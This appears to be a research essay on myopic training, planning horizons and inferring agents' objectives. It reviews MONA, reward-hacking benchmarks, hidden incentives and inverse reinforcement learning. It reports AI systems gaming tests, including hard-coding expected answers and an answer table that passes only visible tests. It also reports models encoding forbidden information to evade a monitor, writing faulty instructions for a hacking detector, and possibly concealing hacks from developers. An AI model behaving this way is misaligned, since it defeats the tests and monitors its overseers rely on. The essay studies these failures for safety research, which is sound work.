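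The remedy was to reduce the weight of the judge's scores to zero between updates 20 and 30, then train on outcomes alone. On three types of editing task, the average score was 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from using only outcomes throughout. On another type, the remedy improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for outcomes alone. The judge's guidance therefore helped early in training and did harm later. This remedy is almost the opposite of MONA's, since it uses outcomes to correct the approval. It suits tasks where the designer can measure the outcome well, which isn't true of the tasks MONA is meant for.

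### What a short horizon costs

MONA makes an agent less likely to learn good strategies that the overseer does not understand. In a 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could produce such a move, because an overseer would not have approved of it beforehand. In Go, ruling out such moves would have no benefit, since the reward for winning is exactly what the designer wants. When the reward may be faulty, a surprising strategy that earns a high reward could be a good new strategy or could be exploiting a flaw in the reward.

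The agent can still improve on its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval reflects the value of following an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert by the stated reward. Unlike an agent that only imitates the expert, it can choose a better action at each step than the expert would have, although the overseer evaluates each action as if the expert would take over afterwards.

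*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), another theoretical paper, considers agents with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe with almost any such objective, although random or simple behaviour would be safe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. This matches the middle range in Camera Dropbox, but the result is about capability in general. It does not imply that shortening the horizon is the best way to limit capability, or that a designer could find the right limit in advance.

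Shortening the agent's horizon does not prevent hacks that earn their reward in a single step. In the programming task, the model could skip the problem in its second step and write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. This code would immediately earn the full reward for passing the tests, so training on one step at a time would still reinforce it. Developers who train chatbots on ratings of individual replies already use a method close to MONA, and this training would still reinforce telling users what they want to hear if users rate those replies highly.

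Whether a hack is single-step or multi-step depends on what the designer counts as a step. If the model in the programming task wrote the tests and the code in one reply and received a single reward for both, writing easy tests would become a single-step hack, and MONA would no longer remove the incentive for it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make each step small enough to evaluate accurately. This may be difficult with very capable agents, which could do serious harm in one short step.

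Because of these costs, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect most hacks and correct the reward. They expected MONA to become more useful as agents learned strategies people could not evaluate, or in settings where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

### Evidence from longer tasks

Camera Dropbox is still the clearest test of how an agent's horizon affects hacking. Other recent studies vary the length of the task, which is related to the horizon but different. A longer task gives an agent more chances to find a loophole, even if its training horizon stays the same.

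*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave language models chains of up to seven tasks that they could complete with tools. Models rarely hacked in chains of one or two tasks. The hacking rate rose moderately up to a length of four, jumped at five and then levelled off. It rose more steeply in models whose training had relied mainly on reinforcement learning for reasoning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* attributes the jump to a change in what the tasks required at that length, so the results do not isolate the effect of length.

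In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied programming tasks ranging from a small file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. They gave agents a full specification and tests of each feature on its own, but withheld tests that combined these features. They measured hacking as the gap between the pass rates on the visible and withheld tests. Almost all the agents did very well on the visible tests. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

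The gap is a loose measure of hacking, because an agent may write pieces of code that work separately but not together, without intending to exploit the tests. Zhao and colleagues found that such failures were much more common than deliberate exploits. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, which suggests part of the gap comes from a lack of skill.

Their experiments also varied how long a program searched for better solutions, which is closer to a limit on planning. At each step, the search program used the visible tests to choose which earlier version to develop, and a coding agent revised it. More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases grew worse. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers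 that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program chose the table because it compared the two only on the visible tests.

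## Does short-horizon training produce a short-sighted agent?

Training only on near-term reward does not guarantee an agent that pursues only near-term reward. Suppose the coin robot can wedge the vault open before it takes the coins, which increases the reward in the next run, and that training reinforces each action only by reward from the current run. If wedging the vault lowers the current run's reward by 0.1, training discourages it. If it leaves that reward unchanged, training neither encourages nor discourages it. A robot that pursues coins in every future run then gets the same reward in training as one that pursues coins only in the current run.

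Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but does not guarantee that an agent won't carry them out. They add that an agent trained this way can still act over long periods, just as a language model trained to predict one token at a time can write a coherent paragraph.

### Selection from outside the training loop

An agent's own training may ignore long-run effects while some other process rewards them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can improve their scores by changing the data they later receive. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by learning about its readers or by making them more predictable. If training rewards only immediate accuracy, the recommender should not learn to change its readers, so the incentive stays hidden.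 Krueger and colleagues built small "unit tests" to find out when such incentives stop being hidden.

In one of them, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

On any step, defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating, but it lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent should therefore cooperate if its discount factor γ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the agent should defect every time, even though constant defection earns −0.5 per step and constant cooperation earns 0.

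With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and tunes their learning rates. After each interval, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% of agents with copies of agents from the best-scoring 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although γ was still 0. The method compares agents by their reward on the last step of the interval. By then, an agent that keeps cooperating earns 0 and one that keeps defecting earns −0.5, so the method copies the cooperator.

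Each of these policies was a single number, the probability of defecting, so it could not contain a plan or a long-term aim. The foresight came from the selection process, but an observer could still explain the agents' cooperation by attributing to them an effective objective with a discount factor above 0.5. Developers who release several versions of a product and keep the one with the best long-run results may unintentionally apply the same kind of selection.

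Cooperation also appeared when the interval was only one step long, so a longer time scale cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suspected that correlation between successive actions also played a part, and they tested this with a simple value-learning agent that had γ = 0 and no outer selection process. If the agent's previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, it would value defecting at 0 and cooperating at −0.5. But an agent that rarely changes its behaviour mostly sees defection follow defection, for a reward of −0.5, and cooperation follow cooperation, for a reward of 0. It can then come to value cooperation as highly as defection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

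Context swapping, the remedy they tried, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever agent arrives next, so the cooperator gains no advantage in selection. In the unit tests, this brought cooperation close to its ordinary level, except with ten agents and one-step intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

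Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service, where showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic and affected how often they came back. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. At accuracies above 60%, it changed those interests more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The researchers had built these effects on readers into the simulation, and all their experiments used toy systems. The results show that an outer selection process can undo the effect of a short training horizon, but not how often this happens in real products.

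### Computation that serves later predictions

A language model's basic training scores each prediction on a single token, but an error in a later prediction can change how the model learns to process earlier tokens. This is because the model's calculations at one position in a text produce internal values, called hidden states, that it can read at later positions.

If θᵢ stands for the model's parameters as used at position i, and ℓⱼ for the error at position j, training follows the gradient

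Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i improve the current prediction. The terms with j > i adjust the calculations at position i to help later predictions, even if the current one gets worse. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) compared ordinary models with models trained without the j > i terms, a method they call myopic training.

Myopic training can help distinguish two explanations for why a model's hidden states contain information about later tokens. Under "pre-caching", the model computes things that are useless for the current token because they will help with later ones. Under "breadcrumbs", the computations that help most with the current token also happen to help with later ones. Myopic training prevents pre-caching, so the amount by which it worsens predictions measures how much pre-caching matters.

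Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task that favours pre-caching. The model receives a random number x at each position. It usually has to report x, but sometimes it has to report the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. This is much easier if the model works out each sine when the number arrives, before the sine is needed. When the sum was required 30% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 on a normalised scale, against 1.03 for the myopic model. Always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26.

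On natural text the difference was small. The researchers trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens, with these results:

| Training | Prediction error (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. It did better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, where it could use all its computation to predict the next token, but it soon fell behind.

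The gap grew with model size in a second set of models, Pythia, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This comparison is less clean than the one with GPT-2 because the Pythia models had ordinary training before the researchers trained them further with or without the later terms. The trend suggests that larger models may do more pre-caching, and even the largest model tested is small by current standards.

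Pre-caching does not amount to a long-term aim. The text is fixed during this kind of training, so a model gains nothing by trying to steer it towards something easier to predict. But the experiments show that scoring one token at a time is not enough to make a network's calculations short-sighted. A designer also has to stop later errors from changing earlier calculations.

### The debate over myopic training

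Richard Ngo, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite, argued in 2020 that myopic training has a considerable downside and no clear safety benefit. He distinguished it from myopic cognition, in which an agent chooses actions without considering their long-term consequences, and saw little reason to expect myopic training to produce myopic cognition.

Ngo's central argument is mathematical. Suppose an overseer gives action a in state s an approval of M(s, a), and training teaches the agent to take whichever action has the highest approval. We can always construct a reward for which a patient agent would make the same choices:

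R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

This is the Bellman equation rearranged, with M in place of Q. For the coin robot with γ = 0.9, suppose the overseer's approval of each action equals the action's true long-term value. Walking into the corridor gets 2.43, and the best action from there gets 2.7. The equivalent reward for walking into the corridor is 2.43 − 0.9 × 2.7 = 0, which is the designer's original reward.

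A network may have to infer that there are three coins two steps ahead before it can predict that walking on will earn an approval of 2.43. Myopic training on far-sighted approval can therefore favour the same reasoning about the future as ordinary training does.

The drawback of myopic training is that the overseer has to judge every action before seeing its results. If an agent sends an email, the overseer has to decide immediately whether it was a good idea, whereas in ordinary training the reward can wait until the reply arrives.

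Ngo also doubted that myopic training would prevent an agent from manipulating its overseer. For example, an agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time and plan to include propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, the propaganda in it may influence the overseer, who then approves the paragraph that leads to it. If the overseer can't predict in such detail, the approval may be too crude to train an agent for difficult engineering work.

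Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition but still defended it, arguing that a small error in approval is less likely to lead to catastrophe than a small error in a reward. An agent may find a long series of actions that exploits an error in its reward, which can make a catastrophic strategy the best one available. This is less likely with approval because the overseer would have to approve of the steps along the way. In the boat race, for example, a person would not have approved of steering in circles. Ngo replied that an overseer who can recognise a bad step could also penalise it through an ordinary reward. Shah thought people were better at giving approval than at designing rewards, and he expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

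Evan Hubinger cared more about myopic cognition than about myopic training, and thought that non-myopic training might also produce it. But he defended one kind of myopic training, in which the agent learns to imitate its overseer. Its score depends only on how closely its answer matches the overseer's, not on anyone's judgement of what the answer would lead to, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating that judgement. Ngo considered this a reasonable exception but doubted that imitation would compete with other methods.

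The equivalence assumes that the agent can't interfere with the feedback. Ngo accepted that an ordinary agent would learn to seek out steps where it could raise its own reward, while a myopic one would not do so systematically. But Ngo thought that in practice an agent would be unlikely to discover such tampering by accident, so a designer should worry more about how it came to want to tamper.

### Aims that reach past the episode

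An episode is one complete attempt at a task. In *Two concepts of an episode*, a section of *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith defines it by the period to which the training gradients are sensitive, and distinguishes this from the period the model's goals cover. For example, a company might reward a model immediately for decisions that seem likely to increase long-term profit. The model could learn to seek the immediate reward, but if the company judges decisions well, the highest-scoring model might be one that aims at long-term profit.

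A long-term aim can also arise without any such reward. Carlsmith suggests that a model that learns to collect gold coins in short episodes might come to want gold coins with no time limit. Limiting that goal to the current episode would not change the model's score unless collecting more coins now meant getting fewer later.

Earlier training may also supply a longer-term aim. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, an essay about models that pursue reward for its own sake, points out that internet text usually refers to an AI system by name, as a single thing. Training that gives a model a consistent character may strengthen this idea. Such a model might then seek reward for every copy of itself, not only the one in the current episode.

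Training works against this aim when one episode affects another. For example, some developers reward a model for honestly reporting, in a separate episode, how it behaved on a task. A model that cares about all its episodes might conceal a hack to keep developers from closing the loophole, and it would then lose reward for dishonesty. Training could then narrow its aim to the current episode, or teach it to hide the wider aim. If episodes don't affect each other, there may be no such pressure. Based on the writer's judgement rather than measurement, the essay tentatively gives a 55% chance that a reward-seeking model cares only about the current episode, a 25% chance that it cares about later episodes and protects that aim from training, and a 20% chance that it cares about them but doesn't protect the aim.

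There is weak experimental evidence that a model can value reward beyond the current episode. Researchers deliberately produced a model that gamed its rewards, then asked it to write instructions for a program that detects such reward hacking. The model wrote faulty instructions, even though the program would not be used in that episode. Alex Meinke considers this mild evidence that the model valued reward for its future copies. But a model that had learned to work against anything that detects reward hacking might have done the same.

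An accident in MONA's loan experiment shows more directly that a model's earlier habits can survive later training. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning an applicant's nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it still avoided mentioning nationality openly and passed the information on in disguised form. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality, and so seldom tried the rewarded behaviour. This reluctance was a habit, not a long-term aim, but an aim from pretraining could persist in the same way if the model rarely tried anything else.

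### Language-model agents trained on short and long runs

Recent experiments that vary the length of training runs for language-model agents mainly measure skill and persistence, which are easy to confuse with how far ahead an agent's aims extend. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, defines an agent's "time horizon" as the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a fixed success rate such as 50%. Developers can lengthen this horizon by improving the software around the same model, which need not change what the model is trying to achieve.

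Training agents with a low step limit can teach them to stop too soon. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web-browsing agents under different step limits. An agent limited to five steps learned quickly but then got worse with further training. In tests, it often stopped early even though it was allowed many more steps. Agents with higher limits learned more slowly but did better on complex sites that required exploration. On simpler sites, the limit made little difference.

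Longer training horizons can produce the opposite fault. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared command-line agents trained with horizons labelled from 4K to 16K. The 4K agent gave up too easily, and the 16K agent was the most persistent at recovering from setbacks. But on some simpler tasks, the 16K agent kept correcting a script that already worked, and sometimes broke it. On one text-editing task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13.0 rounds, while the 16K agent succeeded in three and averaged 23.1. Eight attempts are too few to establish the difference in success, though successful runs also tended to be longer across the full set of tasks.

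*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Training over many turns helped agents mainly by making them better at carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors. It did not consistently improve their individual actions, and its advantage could shrink or reverse when the agents had fewer turns.

Skill at short tasks does not always carry over to long ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned the shortest workflows perfectly in all five training runs, but this did not ensure success on longer ones. When the researchers trained it on workflows four times as long, it completed 17 out of 20.

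In these experiments, training length affected how long an agent kept working, and short training often led to short-sighted behaviour. But an agent may persist for 23 rounds without having a goal beyond the end of its task, or stop after five only out of habit. None of the experiments tested whether agents would give up reward in the current run for a benefit after it ended.

Other researchers have asked language models directly about the future. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gave models choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, although the main analysis left out models whose answers were inconsistent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) found that language models discount the future several times less steeply than people do, but their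 preferences change with the context. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices did not follow a normal pattern of discounting.

Models can therefore express preferences about periods of years even though their basic training scores one token at a time. These preferences probably come from the content of the training text. A stated choice about money is weak evidence of what a model would pursue as an agent. Such preferences are also easy to change. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, made Qwen3-32B much more or less willing to wait for a larger sum by altering its internal activity while it ran. Moderate changes also improved its score on a measure of travel planning.

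## Can the objective be inferred from behaviour?

Behaviour can reveal a lot about an agent's objective, but only if the observer varies the right things and assumes something about how the agent plans. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to find a reward that would explain observed behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds a policy for a given reward. Copying the behaviour is easier, but it doesn't help much in predicting what the agent will do in a new environment.

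### One policy, many rewards

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything an agent does. Many more plausible rewards can also fit the same behaviour. For example, a robot that always takes the coin at the door would do so whether the coin were worth 1 or 100.

An agent that sometimes errs gives more away, because it errs more often when two options are close in value. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent of this kind, which takes every action with some probability and better actions with higher probability. They suppose that the observer knows these probabilities exactly, along with the environment, the discount factor γ and a number λ that sets how random the agent is. Even then, many rewards fit. For any function v that gives each state a number, the reward

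R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly the observed policy π, and v is the agent's value function under that reward.

With ten states and two actions, a reward consists of 20 numbers. The two action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the behaviour supplies only ten independent numbers. The other ten, which are the values of v, remain free. The terms containing v are a form of potential-based shaping, which does not change an agent's choices when the agent uses the discount factor the shaping was designed for.

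If we set v to zero everywhere, the reward is just λ log π(a | s). The agent then seems to value each action for its own sake, and to value more highly the actions it is more likely to take, so we can explain its behaviour without assuming any foresight. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume something close to this. They treat the probability of an action as depending only on its immediate reward, which amounts to assuming that the agent is myopic.

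### When the horizon is unknown too

Suppose an agent takes a reward of 1 now instead of another reward five steps later. It may value the later reward at 3 but have a discount factor of 0.7, which makes that reward worth 0.50 now. Or it may value the later reward at only 1 and have a discount factor of 0.99, which makes it worth 0.95 now. The agent would take the immediate reward in both cases, so this choice alone doesn't show whether it is impatient or places less value on the later reward.

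If we move the later reward to one step away, the first agent switches because 2.1 is more than 1, but the second doesn't because 0.99 is still less than 1.

A single switch rules out some explanations but does not pin down the numbers. For that, we can vary the size of the immediate reward until the agent is indifferent, and repeat this at several delays:

| Agent | Indifferent at a delay of 1 | At 2 | At 5 |
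|---|---|---|---|
| Later reward worth 3, γ = 0.7 | 2.10 | 1.47 | 0.50 |
| Later reward worth 1, γ = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Later reward worth 3, hyperbolic with k = 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Later reward worth 3, no discounting, cut-off after 4 steps | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If the agent discounts exponentially, two delays are enough to infer its discount factor and reward. For the first agent, 1.47/2.10 gives a discount factor of 0.7, and 2.10/0.7 gives a reward of 3. A third delay tests whether the discounting is exponential. An observer who treated the hyperbolic agent as exponential would infer a discount factor of 0.67 and a reward of 2.25 from the first two columns. The observer would then predict indifference at about 0.30 in the last column, but the agent is indifferent at 0.50.

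So far we have assumed that the agent values the immediate reward at its stated size. We need a more general method for environments with many states, where every action leads to further choices.

### Comparing agents with different horizons

Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two known discount factors is usually enough to recover the reward, up to a constant added everywhere. For each discount factor, the formula above expresses the reward in terms of the policy and its value function. The reward is the same in both cases, so setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for every state-action pair, with two unknown values for every state. If the actions have sufficiently varied effects on what happens next, the equations determine the unknowns, apart from the constant.

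Policies observed under two discount factors don't determine the reward if the agent's actions make no difference to the next state. All the actions in a state then yield the same equation, leaving too few equations for the unknowns. Even when the equations have a single solution, small errors in the estimated policies may produce large errors in the inferred reward. The theorem for two discount factors also applies when the policies come from two sufficiently different environments instead.

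A designer can run this experiment on an explicit planner by changing only the discount factor. The experiment is harder to run on a trained network, because retraining it with another discount factor may also change its goal, and the theorem requires the reward to be the same in both runs.

A known deadline can help identify the reward, as a second discount factor can. As the deadline approaches, the agent has fewer future rewards left to influence, so an observer can compare its behaviour at different times. Cao and colleagues show that this comparison can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change with time, the observer knows what the final state is worth, and the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps. The last condition fails if the agent always alternates between two groups of states. Adding c to every reward in the first group and subtracting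 c/γ from every reward in the second would then leave its behaviour unchanged.

Usually, nobody knows the discount factors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) consider several experts who share one reward but plan over different, unknown horizons. Their motivating example is intensive care, where some teams take patients off ventilators more aggressively than others, perhaps because they give more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition.

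In a small test environment, Yao and colleagues found that the behaviour of two experts fitted any pair of discount factors the researchers tried. Each pair implied a different reward, unique up to a constant. About 40% of these rewards led to large errors on new tasks, so guessing the discount factors would have been a poor strategy. With a third expert, only the true discount factors fitted, on a grid with steps of 0.01. The same was true of the three experts in each of the two other environments. Each additional expert adds an equation for each combination of state and action, but only one unknown value for each state and one unknown discount factor, so wrong guesses soon lead to contradictions.

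Practical estimates were rougher than this. One of the algorithms put the three experts at roughly 0, 0.35 and 1, which is the right order but not the right values. Sorting agents from least to most patient therefore seems easier than measuring how patient each one is. The method also requires the experts to share a reward. If one of them wanted something different, that could show up in the estimates as a difference in patience.

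### Predicting what a short-sighted agent would do with more foresight

A designer who observes a short-sighted agent may want to know what it would do with a longer horizon. The agent's behaviour in a single environment is not always enough to determine this, even if the designer knows its discount factor and has unlimited data.

With γₚ = 0.5, the discounting coin robot values the coin at the door at 1 and the walk to the vault at 0.75 under the true rewards. Suppose a second set of rewards adds 2 for entering the corridor and subtracts 4 for every action taken there. At a discount factor of 0.5, these extra terms cancel, because 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0. The robot's choices are the same under both sets, as are the probabilities of its mistakes if it is noisy, so nothing it does in this building could show which set it has. At γ = 0.9, the extra terms come to 2 − 0.9 × 4 = −1.6, which reduces the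 value of the walk from 2.43 to 0.83. A far-sighted robot would therefore walk to the vault with the true rewards but take the coin with the second set.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. In almost any environment where runs eventually end, for every reward there is another that produces the same behaviour in the observed agent but different behaviour in an agent that weights the first step of delay differently. A planner with a cut-off usually gives that step full weight, so the result applies to it whenever the designer's γ is below 1. A second theorem covers discount functions that differ only at longer delays, but it guarantees the ambiguity only in some environments.

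If the agent discounts exponentially, the observer can at least use the inferred reward safely at the agent's own discount factor, because every reward that fits the behaviour gives the same best policy there. An agent with hyperbolic discounting or a moving cut-off has no such discount factor. In general, the rewards that fit its behaviour may imply different best policies for every exponential discounter, including the designer. But these theorems cover behaviour in only one environment, so they don't rule out learning more by changing the environment.

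### Separating the planner from the goal

So far, the observer has known roughly how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward R and a planner p that turns a reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

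Without further assumptions, this is impossible. For any policy and any reward whatever, some planner leads from the one to the other, if only a planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann list three degenerate pairs that fit every policy:

- a planner that ignores its reward, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a greedy planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever action the agent in fact takes and 0 for the others
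- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the second pair's reward reversed in sign

The greedy planner has a discount factor of 0. An observer who is free to choose the reward can therefore describe any agent as completely short-sighted, even one that plans a hundred steps ahead.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the pair. Any pair generates the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are close to this minimum because they consist of the policy plus a line or two of code. A reasonable pair has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, for example, the digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a reasonable pair must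 class this as a bias and quantify it. The policy doesn't contain that information, so Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones.

The last step is the weakest. If the behaviour comes from a planner working towards a goal, a program with those two parts may be the shortest way to generate it. The degenerate pairs have to generate the policy first, so they would be slightly longer. The same kind of argument would also seem to rule out using simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions, which few physicists would accept. But the difference in length is small. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length, and it turns everything the agent wants into something it wants to avoid. I expect simplicity to work better for an artificial agent with an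 explicit search routine than for a person, whose behaviour may not divide neatly into a planner and a goal.

Other researchers accept the result and add assumptions. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who blames hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, when the student has misjudged how long papers take. To avoid assuming the wrong bias, the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the planner. They assumed that the planner works the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that it is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the reward in some of the tasks.

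Learning the planner could beat assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned so imprecisely that its errors outweighed the gain. An exact model of a rational agent did better, even when the assumption of rationality was slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) finds that, under certain conditions, small errors in the model of the person lead to only small errors in the inferred reward.

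Designers of artificial agents are often better placed to infer the objective than observers of people are, because designers who wrote the search routine know the planner and only have to infer the reward. If the planner is itself a product of training, they have to infer both.

### Estimating the planning limit

A common way to model imperfect agents is to assume that they choose better actions more often, with a single number for how reliably they do so. This treats a mistake as equally likely whether the right answer was obvious or took a long search to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the problem with an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. The agent goes to the orange star when the route there is easy to find, but settles for the blue one when an equally long route is harder to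 find. Its preference and the length of the route are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the search.

One method infers the reward and the planning budget together. It works out what a planner would do with each possible budget, then looks for the combination of reward and budgets that makes the observed actions most likely. Planning separately for each budget would normally take a lot of computation, but many search algorithms can stop at any point and return their best answer so far. A single run to the largest budget therefore gives the answers for all the smaller ones.

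Jacob and colleagues tested this on five simulated agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' actions in new positions, compared with 20% for the standard model of noisy choice. The standard model showed no significant difference between the agents. The test favoured the method because the simulated agents planned exactly as the method assumed. The method also matched or outperformed the standard model on human data from chess and from a game in which one player describes a colour for another to pick out. The budgets it inferred from these data correlated with measures of the players' skill and the difficulty of the task.

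An estimated horizon can be too short for reasons unrelated to the agent. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed simulated experts with a discount factor of 0.99 and tried to reproduce their behaviour from limited data. In all four tasks, and with every amount of data, a discount factor below 0.99 reproduced the experts' choices best. A shorter horizon reduces overfitting here, as it did in the planning experiments of Jiang and colleagues. An observer who assumed that the best-fitting horizon was the experts' own would have underestimated how far ahead they planned.

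### Measuring goal-directedness and distance between rewards

Instead of asking which goal an agent has, we can ask how well a particular goal accounts for its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They take a candidate goal and consider agents that pursue it with every degree of competence, each behaving as randomly as its success rate allows. MEG is the predictive accuracy of the best-fitting one, minus that of random guessing:

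MEG = max over p of E[log p(a | s) − log(1/|A|)]

Here p ranges over the policies of these agents, |A| is the number of actions, and the average is over the observed agent's behaviour.

In their example, a mouse can run left or right and can see where the cheese is. If it runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting policy does the same, and its average log probability is −0.50. Random guessing averages −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions. Multiplying the utility of cheese by ten doesn't change the score, and a mouse always scores zero for a goal it can't affect.

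A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, not whether it is good or bad. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could attach a minus sign to agents that do worse than chance, but the ambiguity about horizons would remain. Suppose we reduce the coin robot's decision to a single choice between the coin and the whole trip to the vault. A robot that always takes the coin gets 0.69 for the true coin values with γ = 0.5, and also for γ = 0.9 with a vault worth 1. The score can rule out goals that predict behaviour badly, but it can't distinguish between two that predict it equally well.

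Comparing two rewards directly can mislead in a different way, because a large difference need not matter. A small difference is fairly safe, since Xu and colleagues prove that if an inferred reward is within ε of the true one for every state and action, and the discount factor γ is correct, then acting on the inferred reward loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in value, or 20ε at γ = 0.9. But the two sets of rewards for the discounting coin robot differ by as much as 4 and are still equivalent at a discount factor of 0.5. A sensible measure of the distance between rewards has to ignore shaping, and which changes count as shaping depends on the discount factor.

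Measuring what the designer would lose is often more informative. We find the best policy for the inferred reward and score it by the designer's objective. For the second set of coin rewards, the loss is zero at a discount factor of 0.5. At 0.9, the robot gets 1 instead of 2.43, so the loss is 1.43.

### A language model and a useless key

These methods mostly come from small simulated worlds and from research on people. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied behavioural tests to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model saw a text map of a grid and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and had more walls. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start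 and the goal, which means the model wasn't relying on a quirk of the layout.

They then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one of them passed over a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key.

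The result recalls the agents of Langosco and colleagues that collected more keys than they could use, but the effect is much weaker here. The model may have a slight tendency to treat keys as worth having, or it may assume from its training texts that a key on a map is there for a reason. The second would be a mistaken belief, not a goal. The experiment also didn't vary delay or the model's reasoning budget, so it can't distinguish a preference for keys from a failure to work out that they were useless.

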